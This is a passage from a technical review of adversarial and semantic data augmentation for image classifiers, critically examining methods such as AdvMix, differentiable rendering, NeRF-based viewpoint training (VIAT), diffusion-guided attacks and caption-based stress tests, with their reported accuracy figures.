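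By a rough count, the five starts alone probably don't explain AdvMix's steady score. Five passes through MNIST's 60,000 training digits give 300,000 draws. At 99% red, random mixing should have produced about 3,000 green or blue digits, and the classifier scored 83.18%. At 99.9% red, choosing the worst of five draws would yield at most about 1,500, yet AdvMix scored 85.00%. If the generator reproduces colours in the proportions of its training data, the gradient steps probably turned some red digits green or blue.

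With the unbiased generator, random mixing scores about 3.5 points higher than adversarial mixing. This may be because a linear classifier can't fit everything, so improving its worst case slightly lowers its average accuracy, which is what the test measures. Gowal and colleagues suggest instead that adversarial training can be unstable, but this is less likely because an unstable method would probably not score 85.07, 85.02 and 85.00 with three different generators. The advantage of gradient search isn't general either, since random settings of AttGAN's attributes fooled the classifier of Joshi and colleagues more often than gradient search did.

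### Smile detection on CelebA

For the face experiments, Gowal and colleagues used a pretrained StyleGAN and measured accuracy on CelebA's unaltered test photographs. They also attacked each classifier with AdvMix's own search, using ten starts and 20 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smile task and for the hardest of the three unnamed attributes:

| Training method | Smile | Smile, attacked | Attribute 4 | Attribute 4, attacked |
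|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.22 | 18.60 | 78.05 | 0.23 |
| Pixel attacks, 4/255 | 91.11 | 60.93 | 76.61 | 9.74 |
| Pixel attacks, 8/255 | 89.29 | 56.19 | 74.39 | 5.68 |
| Random mixing | 90.36 | 23.51 | 76.41 | 0.42 |
| AdvMix | 92.29 | 74.55 | 79.47 | 47.95 |

On unaltered photographs, AdvMix makes about a fifth fewer errors in classifying smiles than standard training (7.71% against 9.78%). Random mixing uses the same generator but gains only 0.14 points, so the benefit seems to come from choosing hard images, not just adding varied ones. Gowal and colleagues suspect that CelebA's test photographs differ slightly in fine style from its training photographs, and that AdvMix covers the difference. They report one figure per method, so the 2-point gain is encouraging but uncertain.

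Training on pixel attacks lowers accuracy on unaltered images for three of the four attributes, but on smiles, training with the smaller radius gives accuracy 0.89 points higher than standard training. The paper nevertheless says that training on pixel attacks consistently lowers this accuracy.

AdvMix's lead is much larger under attack, but the attack uses the same generator and almost the same search as AdvMix's training. Wong and Kolter's attack results have the same circularity. Training on pixel attacks does not use the generator, yet it raises smile-classification accuracy under attack from 18.60% to 60.93%, so some of the damage from changing fine codes may resemble the damage from small pixel changes.

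### Encoding errors and missing variations

AdvMix trains on the generator's version of each photograph but keeps the photograph's original label. If the encoder smooths away a faint smile, the classifier receives a neutral face labelled "smiling". Gowal and colleagues don't report how often people still see the right label after encoding. They also don't include a classifier trained on encoded photographs without mixing, which would show how much encoding lowers accuracy. Random mixing scores 1.64 points below standard training on attribute 4. Either encoding errors or fine codes that affect the label could explain this gap.

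The search also can't produce variations that the generator lacks. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compares the objects in real and generated photographs of churches, and finds that the generator drops people, cars and fences. In the digit experiment, green and blue were rare but present. If the generator had dropped them, AdvMix would probably have failed along with random mixing. Encoding a real image can at least reveal such gaps, because objects that the generator can't draw are missing from the reconstruction.

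Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, criticise AdvMix for the computation needed to encode a whole dataset, for changing only fine codes, and for performing worse than random mixing when the generator is unbiased. Their method starts from images generated by StyleGAN, so it needs no encoding, and it searches coarse and fine codes in separate groups of layers. They argue that coarse changes don't alter the label. This can't be true in general, because changing the coarse codes can add or remove eyeglasses, which would make the labels wrong when training an eyeglasses detector.

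To keep the label correct, they limit the search to images that fool the classifier in fewer than about ten steps. Unlike Gowal and colleagues, they also had people check the labels. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 altered images of scenes, cars and cats, and the majority agreed with the intended label for 99.2% of them. This is strong evidence for these categories, but not for finer distinctions such as a faint smile. Training on such images raised accuracy on unaltered scenes from 88.9% to 89.5%. The classifier averaged 42.1% accuracy on four kinds of attack absent from its training (pixel noise, spatial distortion, recolouring and perceptual attacks). A classifier trained on PGD pixel attacks averaged 25.6% on the same four, even though it had trained on one of them.

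### Latent search in 2025 and 2026

The label-independence assumption always holds when the task is to distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) train detectors for this task in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*. The generator's output is AI-generated whatever latent code it starts from, so no search over codes can make the label wrong.

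One method uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that gradually turns random noise into a picture. It keeps the text fixed and adjusts the starting noise by gradient descent, for up to 100 steps, until a detector of AI-generated images classifies the picture as a real photograph. Further training on 6,000 such pictures raised the detector's average accuracy from 79.20% to 94.63% on images from eight generators, while training on pixel attacks reached 83.49% at best.

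This is a big gain from few images, but the comparison doesn't include 6,000 ordinary pictures from the same generator, so we can't tell how much the search contributed. The gain also depends on the detector. A smaller network improved from 70.18% to 74.13% on average, but fell from 99.30% to 84.11% on images from the Stable Diffusion version used in training. On Chameleon, a collection of real-world AI images, the best detector detected only 33.93% of the fakes.

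Face recognition is a harder case because changing a face too much changes who it appears to show. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) encodes faces in the latent space of StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator. It then moves each code by an L2 distance of at most β so that the recognition system no longer matches the face to another photograph of the same person. The main directions the search finds include ageing, head pose and face width, so it covers changes of shape that AdvMix leaves out.

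Training used β = 3 and only three gradient steps per image. On the Labeled Faces in the Wild test set, a recognition network's accuracy under a much longer search rose from 70.8% to 84.3% at β = 2 and from 39.5% to 50.7% at β = 3. It also rose from 33.8% to 47.2% against the strongest setting of DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack that the training had not included. Accuracy on unaltered faces didn't fall. On another test set, the gain at β = 3 was only 0.7 points, about one pair of photographs out of 156.

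Shapira and colleagues avoided training on DiffPrivate because it is slow and seems to hide faint pixel noise in its edits. Methods that remove noise restore up to 36.6 points of accuracy against DiffPrivate, but at most 6 against Shapira and colleagues' own attack. Searching a latent code therefore doesn't guarantee a semantic change. Adding pixel attacks to the training changed robustness to their own attack by only about a point either way. This differs from the smile experiment, perhaps because their search changes much more than colour and lighting.

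Shapira and colleagues' user study raises doubts about the training labels. They showed pairs of photographs to 181 people, who judged about 85% of the unaltered pairs correctly. When one photograph in a same-person pair had been through the attack, participants recognised the person 64.8% of the time at β = 1 and 33.2% at β = 3. The paper describes β = 3 as a stress test rather than a realistic setting, but it is also the training radius, and a single training step is long enough to reach it. Three steps may alter faces less than the attacks in the study did, but many training images probably still show a face that most people would take for someone else. This may be acceptable for recognising people who disguise themselves, but it means human judgement is no longer a reliable guide to which matches are right.

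Encoding is also still slow. For a training set of 52,269 pairs, it took about 4.7 days of computing on one graphics card, plus 4.3 days to adjust the generator to the faces, even with 150 steps per image instead of AdvMix's 2,000.

Another group of methods tries to stop classifiers from relying on irrelevant cues by training them on counterfactuals, which are images edited to change the classifier's answer. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds a teacher that accepts or discards each edited image before training. The teacher can be a person who compares the original with the edit, or a network trained on data without the misleading cue. A control that accepts images at random helps separate the effect of the screening from that of extra data. Such screening would catch the dark-haired person labelled "blond", but it requires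 someone's time or a second, better classifier.

The search may become faster. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) learns separate components of an image's code and uses them to generate training data for correcting a classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a single formula to move one component to the edge of the range found in real data, then generates the image with a diffusion model. The formula replaces the repeated passes through the generator that make AdvMix slow, and limiting the component to that range should help keep the edit within the variation that real images contain.

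## Rendering an object from other viewpoints

Searching StyleGAN's codes can change the pose of a head, but no code specifies the camera's position, and other features may change along with the pose. Surrogates that model the scene in three dimensions instead store a description of the object and render it from any camera position, so the object stays the same while the view changes.

### Gradients at the edge of an object

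Graphics programs usually describe an object as a mesh, a surface of small triangles joined at their corners. To draw it, a renderer projects the corners onto the image, finds the nearest triangle covering each pixel, and calculates the pixel's colour from that triangle's material and the lights. Every step is differentiable except the choice of triangle (Kato, Beker and colleagues, *Differentiable Rendering*, 2020). Gradients for materials and lights are therefore easy to calculate, but the gradient for the position of a plain-coloured triangle is zero at nearly every pixel, as with the hard-edged square. *GenDR* (2022) notes that ordinary renderers are technically differentiable almost everywhere, but their gradients aren't necessarily meaningful.

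One remedy leaves the rendered image unchanged and replaces only the gradient. In *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017) calculate how far a triangle's corner would have to move before an edge reached the centre of a given pixel. They divide the resulting change in the pixel's value by this distance to get the derivative. If the square's edge had to move three pixels to reach a background pixel, that pixel's derivative would be (0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2 instead of zero. Their rule keeps the derivative only if the change would lower the loss. An attacker who wants to raise the classification loss should therefore minimise its negative, because otherwise the rule discards the useful gradients.

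These replacement gradients can be wrong. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) compares this renderer and an older one, OpenDR, on a lit plane that moves sideways. Both estimate derivatives from brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, so they give non-zero derivatives around the highlights, where the correct value is zero.

Another remedy smooths the picture itself. In *Soft Rasterizer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) let every triangle cover every pixel to some degree:

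D = sigmoid(±d²/σ)

Here d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, and the sign is positive inside the triangle and negative outside. With the default σ of 0.0001, D is 0.5 on the edge, 0.73 at a distance of 0.01 inside it, and 0.27 at the same distance outside. The pixel's colour is a weighted average over all the triangles and the background, with more weight on triangles that cover the pixel well and are close to the camera. Even a hidden triangle receives a gradient, which helps when an object has to turn a long way. The rendered object is slightly blurred and transparent, however, and a larger σ makes the search smoother but the picture less realistic.

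The most accurate approach treats a pixel as the average over a small area, because that average changes smoothly as an edge crosses the area. The renderer Redner estimates this average from random samples and places extra samples on the edges to get the derivative. Kato, Beker and colleagues list slow rendering and noisy gradients as the main drawbacks. They consider a later method impractical for training a network because, although it doesn't have to find the edges, it still takes between a few seconds and tens of seconds per image. *Rasterized Edge Gradients* (2024) keeps the ordinary picture and calculates gradients only from edges between pairs of neighbouring pixels.

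### Semantic counterexamples

*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) used Redner to attack and retrain image classifiers. It started from 3D models of 12 kinds of object, such as cars, boats and helmets, so it didn't have to infer a scene from a photograph. The attack took five gradient steps on the camera angle and the positions of the mesh's vertices.

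The strongest attack tested lowered the accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network, from 98.6% to 48.5%. Changing the camera angle alone lowered it to 54.3%, changing the shape alone lowered it only to 89.2%, and changing the lighting made no difference. Thirty participants still named the altered objects correctly 98% of the time, so the labels were nearly always right.

Jain and colleagues argue that gradient search finds useful images with fewer samples than random sampling, but their own results count against this. Their baseline took five views of each object using Halton sampling, which spreads its draws evenly over a range. If any view fooled the classifier, they kept the one with the most confident error. This reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 27.4%, well below its accuracy under every gradient attack, although it changed only the camera angle. Five gradient steps also need about five renderings,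 plus the backward passes, so Halton sampling probably took less computation. It turned the camera by up to 0.75 radians (43 degrees). A gradient attack with five steps of 0.15 radians could turn it just as far, but left accuracy at 52.9%. Ordinary random draws from the same range left accuracy at 58.2%, a surprisingly large gap from Halton sampling for so few draws.

They replaced half of the training images with counterexamples and retrained the classifiers for another 20 epochs. They then ran new attacks on the retrained classifiers using 232 test images. VGG-16 scored between 79.7% and 91.8%, compared with 48.3% to 68.5% before retraining, and lost at most 1.3 points on unaltered images.

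The results for ResNet-50, another standard network, are much less convincing. Its retrained versions scored from 33.1% to 86.2%, but the size of the gain is unknown because the table gives the same scores before retraining as for VGG-16, presumably a copying error. In a separate test on all 3,670 test images, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 61.2% under the type of attack that later reduced one retrained version to 33.1%, so retraining may have made that version worse. Jain and colleagues also didn't retrain on the Halton or random views, so the experiment doesn't show that gradients produce better training images than sampling.

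They did infer scenes from images in a second experiment, on detecting cars in a synthetic driving dataset. A system called 3D-SDN works in three stages:

1. It separates the image into a map of its regions, a 3D description of the cars, and codes for their textures.
2. The attack changes these descriptions, for example by turning a car.
3. A generative network draws the scene again.

Changing the position, orientation and shape of cars together lowered the detector's mean average precision, a standard score out of 100, from 99.4 to 65.9. Retraining raised it to 72.8 but lowered the score on unaltered scenes to 84.7, a loss about twice as large as the gain on altered scenes. Participants rated the realism of these edits at 4.74 out of 10, compared with 6.35 for Redner's. Inferring the scene is clearly the weak step, because the system leaves artefacts even when it changes nothing, and Jain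 and colleagues had to train the detector on redrawn scenes before they could begin.

### A radiance field fitted to many views

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) build the 3D model from pictures, so they can use objects known only from photographs, unlike methods that require a finished model. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* introduced their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT). An extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, added a certification method.

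The surrogate is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that stores one object or scene. It takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour c and a density τ, which is zero in empty air and high in solid matter. To calculate a pixel, the renderer follows the line of sight from the camera through that pixel, evaluates the network at M points along it, and adds up their colours:

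C = Σₘ Tₘ · (1 − exp(−τₘδₘ)) · cₘ, where Tₘ = exp(−Σ_{j<m} τⱼδⱼ)

The distance from point m to the next one is δₘ. The factor in brackets is the opacity of the stretch between them, and Tₘ is the share of light that gets through everything in front of that stretch. Suppose the line crosses empty air, then a surface of brightness 0.8 with τδ = 2, then a solid background of brightness 0.2. The surface has an opacity of 1 − e⁻², or about 0.86, and lets through the remaining 0.14. The pixel's value is therefore about 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.72.

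Fitting the network requires many pictures of the object with known camera positions. Training renders the pixels of these pictures with this formula and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the rendered and real values. VIAT uses Instant-NGP, a much faster version of NeRF.

The formula never has to choose a nearest surface. The picture changes smoothly as the camera moves, so the problem with edges largely disappears.

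### Searching for harmful viewpoints

A viewpoint v consists of six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. VIAT searches for a probability distribution p over viewpoints instead of a single worst one:

min over θ of the sum over objects of [ max over p of E_p[ L(f(R(v); θ), y) ] + λH(p) ]

R(v) is the rendered picture, and H(p) is the entropy of p, which is higher when p is more spread out. The weight λ is 0.01. A classifier often fails in several separate regions of viewpoints, so p is a mixture of 15 Gaussians that can cover more than one of them. Ruan and colleagues also expect a distribution to reduce the effect of differences between the NeRF and the real object. This is plausible because a rendering fault visible from only one exact angle can't raise the average loss much.

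Although NeRF is differentiable, VIAT doesn't differentiate the loss through the renderer. Rendering a full image with gradients takes too much memory, so Ruan and colleagues estimate the gradient from samples. They draw random viewpoints from the mixture, render them, and measure the loss of each. For the mean μ of one Gaussian with standard deviation s and weight w in the mixture, the classification part of the update is the average of

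L · s · r / w

over its samples, where r is the standard normal number that produced the sample. Take a single Gaussian with s = 0.1 and w = 1, and suppose a draw of r = +1 gives a loss of 3 and a draw of r = −1 gives a loss of 1. The average is (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 0.1, so the mean moves towards the viewpoint with the higher loss. Only the entropy term uses an exact gradient. The renderer could be any program that produces pictures, and with just six numbers to search, 100 samples per step seem to be enough.

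Searching again for every object in every epoch would be slow, so VIAT searches for 50 steps per object at the start. In each later epoch, it updates the viewpoint distribution of only one randomly chosen object per class, for ten steps. Harmful viewpoints are similar for objects of the same class, so about half the time VIAT draws an object's viewpoint from the distribution of another object in its class, to keep the viewpoints varied late in training. The classifier trains for 60 epochs, with one rendered image for every 32 ordinary photographs.

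On one V100 graphics card, finding the distribution for one object takes 3 minutes, compared with 8 hours for an earlier attack called ViewFool. This comparison overstates the new search's advantage, because some of the speed comes from Instant-NGP, which can accelerate ViewFool too. If the 3 minutes correspond to the 50 initial steps, the initial search over 900 training objects takes about 45 hours, and the later updates take roughly another 60. The initial search and updates together require about ten million renderings.

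### Accuracy under worst-case viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues made the IM3D dataset for these experiments. It has 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes, with nine per class for training and one for testing. The images used as photographs are computer renderings, so the true generative process was available, as with CLEVR-Singles. Training on direct renderings of the same viewpoints would have shown how much the NeRF's errors reduced accuracy.

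The table gives accuracy in percent. The attack columns give accuracy on rendered viewpoints that each attack found for the classifier being tested. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet-50.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, ViewFool | ResNet-50, VIAT's attack | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, ViewFool | ViT-B/16, VIAT's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
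| Photographs only | 85.60 | 8.28 | 8.98 | 92.88 | 25.70 | 29.10 |
| Plus common views | 85.76 | 16.52 | 19.30 | 92.78 | 43.32 | 46.48 |
| Plus random views | 85.82 | 34.80 | 33.52 | 92.78 | 62.03 | 67.34 |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.66 | 55.12 | 58.75 | 92.70 | 79.53 | 82.03 |
| VIAT | 85.70 | 59.84 | 59.61 | 92.56 | 82.81 | 83.13 |

VIAT raises accuracy under attack by more than 50 points and loses almost no accuracy on photographs. Training on random views provides a proper control for the search, which the AGAT experiments lacked. For ResNet-50, random views raise accuracy under VIAT's attack by about 25 points, and the search adds another 26. For ViT-B/16, random views account for 38 of the 54 points gained. Using a mixture of 15 Gaussians matters much less, since ViewFool's single Gaussian already gives most of the benefit.

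The comparison doesn't include a test at random viewpoints, so it doesn't measure how much VIAT helps when the viewpoint isn't chosen to be difficult. Random search already fools ordinary classifiers often. It fooled ResNet-50 64.1% of the time, compared with 92.1% for VIAT's search with one Gaussian.

The paper also presents ImageNet-V+, a benchmark of 100,000 difficult views, on which VIAT raises ViT-B/16's accuracy from 11.80% to 75.49%. The views show all 1,000 IM3D objects, including the 900 used in training, so the benchmark mostly tests new views of familiar objects. Even so, VIAT brings ResNet-50 only to 31.28%. The benchmark's views were chosen to fool a different network, so it is unclear why this is so much lower than the 59.61% ResNet-50 reaches under a direct attack. Models trained on pixel attacks also do poorly on the benchmark.

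### Accuracy on other images

Tests on images from outside IM3D avoid the circularity of attacking through the surrogate used in training. The scores here are for ResNet-50:

| Test images | Photographs only | Plus random views | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet (household objects at odd angles) | 35.92 | 36.02 | 37.39 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 45.06 | 45.09 | 46.51 |
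| CO3D (videos of everyday objects) | 64.68 | 64.90 | 66.04 |
| OOWL (multi-view images) | 51.41 | 51.24 | 52.13 |
| MIRO (multi-view images) | 57.41 | 58.78 | 65.86 |

VIAT raised accuracy for all five classes tested on Objectron, a collection of videos filmed by moving around real objects. The gains ranged from 0.45 points for shoes to 5.51 for cameras, with an average of 2.3.

These gains are far smaller than the 50 points gained under attack, partly because ordinary videos and photographs contain few of the worst angles. The NeRF's errors and the synthetic objects may also limit how much carries over, but the results don't separate these causes.

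Still, this is better evidence for an adversarial search than most of the methods so far provide. Random views add almost nothing on four of the five datasets, while VIAT adds between 0.7 and 1.5 points on those four and 8.5 on MIRO. The table has one score per method, so a one-point difference could be chance, but VIAT is ahead on all five datasets. It is less clear that the classifier has learned about viewpoints in particular, because the gain on ImageNet-R, where most of the difficulty comes from artistic style, is about as large as the gain on ObjectNet.

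### Certifying a range of viewpoints

The certification method, ViewRS, uses randomized smoothing, as Wong and Kolter did, but adds the noise to the six numbers that describe the viewpoint. It then counts the classifier's predictions on 1,000 rendered views of each object as votes.

The certified radius uses scaled units, where 0.1 is a tenth of the distance from the middle of each allowed range to its end. That is 18 degrees for the camera's widest rotation and 3 and 7 degrees for the other two rotations. The certificate limits the total distance, so it doesn't cover the largest change in all six numbers at once.

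VIAT raises ResNet-50's average certified radius from 0.105 to 0.150, and the share of objects with a correct certified answer from 41% to 77%. For ViT-B/16, the radius rises from 0.167 to 0.201 and the share from 78% to 94%. With 1,000 samples and the noise level used here, even a unanimous vote can certify a radius of only about 0.246, so ViT-B/16 is fairly close to the maximum. Ruan and colleagues centre every certificate on the same viewpoint, which is a natural one for most objects. Many of the harmful viewpoints are probably far outside the certified range, and the certificates cover images rendered by the NeRF, not photographs.

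### What a 3D surrogate controls and what it needs

A NeRF takes the camera's exact position as an input, and the label stays correct because moving a camera can't turn a chair into a table. Some angles may still show too little of the chair for anyone to recognise it. An editing network like AttGAN doesn't allow such exact control or guarantee that the label stays correct.

VIAT needs a separate NeRF for every training object, built from many views with camera positions. A typical ImageNet photograph shows its object once, from one side, so VIAT can't produce new views of it. Its rendered images therefore come from nine objects per class, and the rest of the training set is unchanged. Variety among objects matters because, according to Ruan and colleagues, earlier adversarial training on rendered poses by Alcorn and colleagues helped only with the objects used in training.

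A NeRF of this kind also records the object's colours under the lights in the pictures. The search can move the camera but can't change the lighting, material or shape. A mesh allows all of these changes, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments, but somebody has to build the mesh first.

Gaussian splatting could make the search easier. It represents a scene as soft, coloured blobs, each with a position, shape and opacity, and can render them in real time. This might remove the memory problem that led VIAT to estimate gradients from samples. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on the blobs themselves to mislead an object detector.

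In their other attack, Hull and colleagues give a car a misleading texture that is visible only from certain directions. This is possible because a blob's colour can depend on the viewing angle, which is useful for reflections. A training method that searched over every property of the blobs could fill its training set with such misleading pictures. Restricting the search to the camera, as VIAT does, would prevent this.

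Other recent work concerns the reliability of the reconstruction. *AdvSplat* (2026) deals with attacks on feed-forward splatting models, which predict the blobs from a few pictures instead of fitting them to each scene. *DefenseSplat* (2026) uses frequency filtering to make splatting more robust. Feed-forward models could make robust training faster by removing VIAT's slow fitting of every object, but a manipulated input picture could then spoil all the training views made from it.

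## Editing images through text descriptions

A text-to-image model needs only a caption, not the many views of every object that a NeRF requires. Changing the caption from "a photo of a dragonfly" to "a photo of a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup" makes an edit that a list of attribute switches like AGAT's probably wouldn't include. Captions give much looser control than a NeRF, though, because the model may redraw the whole scene when one word changes.

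### From noise and a caption to an image

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, set out the standard equations. Training mixes a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing but noise remains. A network receives x_t and the step number t, and learns to predict the noise. Its prediction ε̂ gives an estimate of the clean picture:

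x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates the clean picture, then mixes in slightly less noise than before:

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · ε̂

Bouras and colleagues use 50 such steps. A single step would not be enough, because the early estimates are poor. If the predicted noise at one pixel is off by 0.1, the estimate of the clean pixel is off by 0.17 when a_t is 0.25, and by about 1, the whole range from black to white, when a_t is 0.01.

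The caption enters through the noise prediction. A text encoder turns the words into a list of numbers, the caption's embedding, which the network receives along with x_t. With classifier-free guidance, a technique covered in *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), the network predicts the noise twice, with the caption c and without it:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, none) + s · (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, none))

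At s = 1 this equals the prediction with the caption. A larger s exaggerates the caption's effect, so the picture usually matches it more closely. Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL run all the steps on a compressed latent code and decode it into pixels at the end.

### Steering generation with a loss

In principle, an inner search could follow the classifier's gradient back through the generator to the caption's embedding or the starting noise, as AdvMix does with StyleGAN's codes. But the generator produces a picture by applying its network 50 times in sequence, so the chain rule multiplies 50 sets of derivatives. The computer has to store every step's intermediate results or recompute them. The product can also grow very large or shrink toward zero. If each step stretched the gradient by 10%, 50 steps would multiply it by 117, and if each step shrank it by 10%, about half a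 percent would remain.

In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out another problem: a search through the whole chain may fool the generator instead of the classifier, so that the picture no longer fits the caption. They compared their method with SD-NAE, an earlier one that optimises through the whole chain. SD-NAE took about 24 seconds per picture, against 7 for theirs, and its pictures were about nine times as far from their unattacked counterparts on a perceptual distance measure.

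The alternative that needs less computation is to adjust the half-finished picture between steps, using a gradient from the classifier alone. The loss is then calculated on a noisy picture, and the direction that raises it at one step may be useless a few steps later. Hu and colleagues therefore generate a rough version of the finished picture before each adjustment, in at most four large steps, and calculate the loss on that. With one classifier guiding the search, the share of pictures that fooled a range of classifiers rose from 43.3% without the rough version to 54.7% with one large step and 60.1% with up to four. The time per picture rose from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds.

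To keep the label correct, they generate an unattacked image alongside each attacked one and limit the distance between the two. They suggest the method could supply training data but don't test this.

Bouras and colleagues steer generation without differentiating through the denoising network. Their diffusion model generates LiDAR scans (laser distance measurements) from a map of the correct label for each pixel, and a segmentation network then has to recover those labels. They don't steer during the first half of the denoising steps, so that the scene can take shape. After each later step, they decode the latent code, calculate the segmentation loss, and move the code a fixed distance s in the direction that raises the loss.

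At s = 6, this lowered the segmentation score by 46.8% on the network that guided the search and by 40.1% on another network. The scans were about as close to real ones as unsteered scans were (distances of 108.6 and 106.9, where lower is better). Bouras and colleagues argue that such attacks transfer better between networks than pixel attacks of similar strength and realism. Their table supports this for SegPGD, a version of PGD for segmentation, at one setting, a pixel limit of 0.004. At a limit of 0.016, SegPGD did better than the steered scans on all three measures, lowering the two scores by 91.6% and 60.0% and producing scans slightly closer to real ones (107.8).

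The percentages also start from a very low base. Before any attack, the two networks scored 9.2 and 18.9 out of 100 on the generated scans. Scores this low make the images doubtful as training data, even before the search changes them.

### The Goldilocks Zone: searching over captions

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale avoid these gradients in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*. They search over captions by trial and selection, and use the image generator only to draw the results. The "Goldilocks zone" refers to changes larger than a pixel attack but smaller than a move to a different kind of image, such as a sketch.

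For image classification, the search starts from the caption "a photo of a", followed by the correct label. Each round then has five steps:

1. The language model GPT-6 Luna writes ten variants of the caption. Each adds another object or creature, changes a visual property of the labelled object, or changes the setting. The label must stay in the text word for word, and changes of style are forbidden.
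2. A second language model, Llama 3.1-8B, scores each caption's perplexity, and the program discards those that score 80 or more.
3. SDXL draws one image for each remaining caption.
4. An object detector, OWL-ViT, looks for the labelled object, and the program discards images in which it finds none.
5. A proxy classifier, usually ResNet-50, calculates the loss on each surviving image. The caption of the image with the highest loss starts the next round, and its edit stays in place.

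After three rounds, the dragonfly has a blurred pond behind it, tiny planets orbiting it and a porcelain teacup beneath it.

Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that a language model gives to each successive piece of text. A score of 80 means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely continuations. The filter removes garbled text, but it can pass a fluent caption that describes an impossible scene, such as the one with orbiting planets. The instructions to GPT-6 Luna also loosen after the first round, from edits that are "unusual yet physically plausible" to a highly distinct element that will "further distract the scene".

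In the terms used for other surrogates, this is a sampling search with at most ten candidates per round. It is also barely an edit of a photograph. Because the first caption contains only the label, nothing else from the source photograph reaches the new image, and every photograph of a dragonfly starts from the same sentence. (For questions about pictures, Sivakumar and colleagues start from a human-written caption of the photograph, which keeps more of the scene.)

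The images are certainly hard. Classification accuracy fell by about 45% across several datasets, and the accuracy of vision-language models at answering questions about pictures fell by about 23%. The proxy classifier was weaker than the models under test, so the images weren't tailored to those models' particular quirks. Difficulty rises steeply with each round, whichever generator draws the images. The table gives average accuracy in percent for four ImageNet classifiers:

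| Image generator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 77.0 | 49.5 | 24.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.3 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| PixArt-Σ | 61.3 | 40.5 | 21.3 |

A second comparison, apparently with the same SDXL set-up, gives 31.6% for the third round, so differences of a few points mean little here.

Accuracy fell by no more than 1% on images generated from the unedited captions, so their artificial look doesn't explain the drop on images from edited captions. Sivakumar and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 networks with existing kinds of robust training, using pixel attacks and two kinds of augmentation, and found no significant improvement over ordinary training.

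### Missing objects and extra objects

Some of the errors may be due to the images rather than the classifiers. Sivakumar and colleagues generated 699 images without the detector so that they could compare its decisions with people's. Seven people looked at about 100 images each and reported whether they saw the labelled object, the object the model had named, both or neither. The detector's decisions matched people's reports on 521 images. The detector rejected 99 images in which people saw the labelled object and accepted 79 in which they didn't.

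The main text describes the detector's score of 84% as recall, and the appendix describes it as precision. Both fit the counts, but precision seems more likely, because a recall of 84% would mean the detector caught only one of the 80 images without the object. In either case, between 13% and 16% of the images that passed the detector lacked the labelled object.

The share could be much higher among the images that the search selects, because a picture without a dragonfly gives a high loss for "dragonfly". On ImageNet, roughly six of the ten candidates survive each round. If each had an independent 15% chance of lacking the object, at least one would lack it in 62% of rounds. The caption that made SDXL leave the object out would then start the next round. People would have to label the selected images to settle this, and it isn't clear that the 699 were among them.

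Extra objects cause another difficulty. When a picture shows a dragonfly beside a hot-air balloon, the test counts "balloon" as an error even though a balloon is there. Edits that add another object or creature lowered accuracy nearly as much as all the kinds of edit together. Among the edits that six different proxy classifiers all ranked as hardest, hot-air balloons and telephone booths lowered other models' accuracy the most, by 11.9 and 9.4 points. ImageNet has classes for balloons and pay phones. Rooms, ceilings and chandeliers, which were also often selected, lowered accuracy by 2 or 3 points. Sivakumar and colleagues don't report how often people answered "both", which would have shown how many errors were of this kind.

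### Comparison with LANCE

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, keeps much more of the original photograph. One model writes a caption for a test photograph, and another changes one thing in the caption, such as the breed of the dogs pulling a sled. The method then runs the diffusion process in reverse to find noise from which the generator can reproduce the photograph. The generator starts again from this noise with the new caption, reusing parts of the network's internal activity from the original. This changes the dogs and leaves most of the scene as it was.

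On 15 ImageNet classes, LANCE lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by 4.2 to 8.0 points. Reconstructing the photographs without an edit changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so almost all of the drop comes from the edits. When 15 people checked 50 edited images, the original label was still plausible for 95%. LANCE's mistakes included changing a typewriter into a stapler in an image labeled "space bar".

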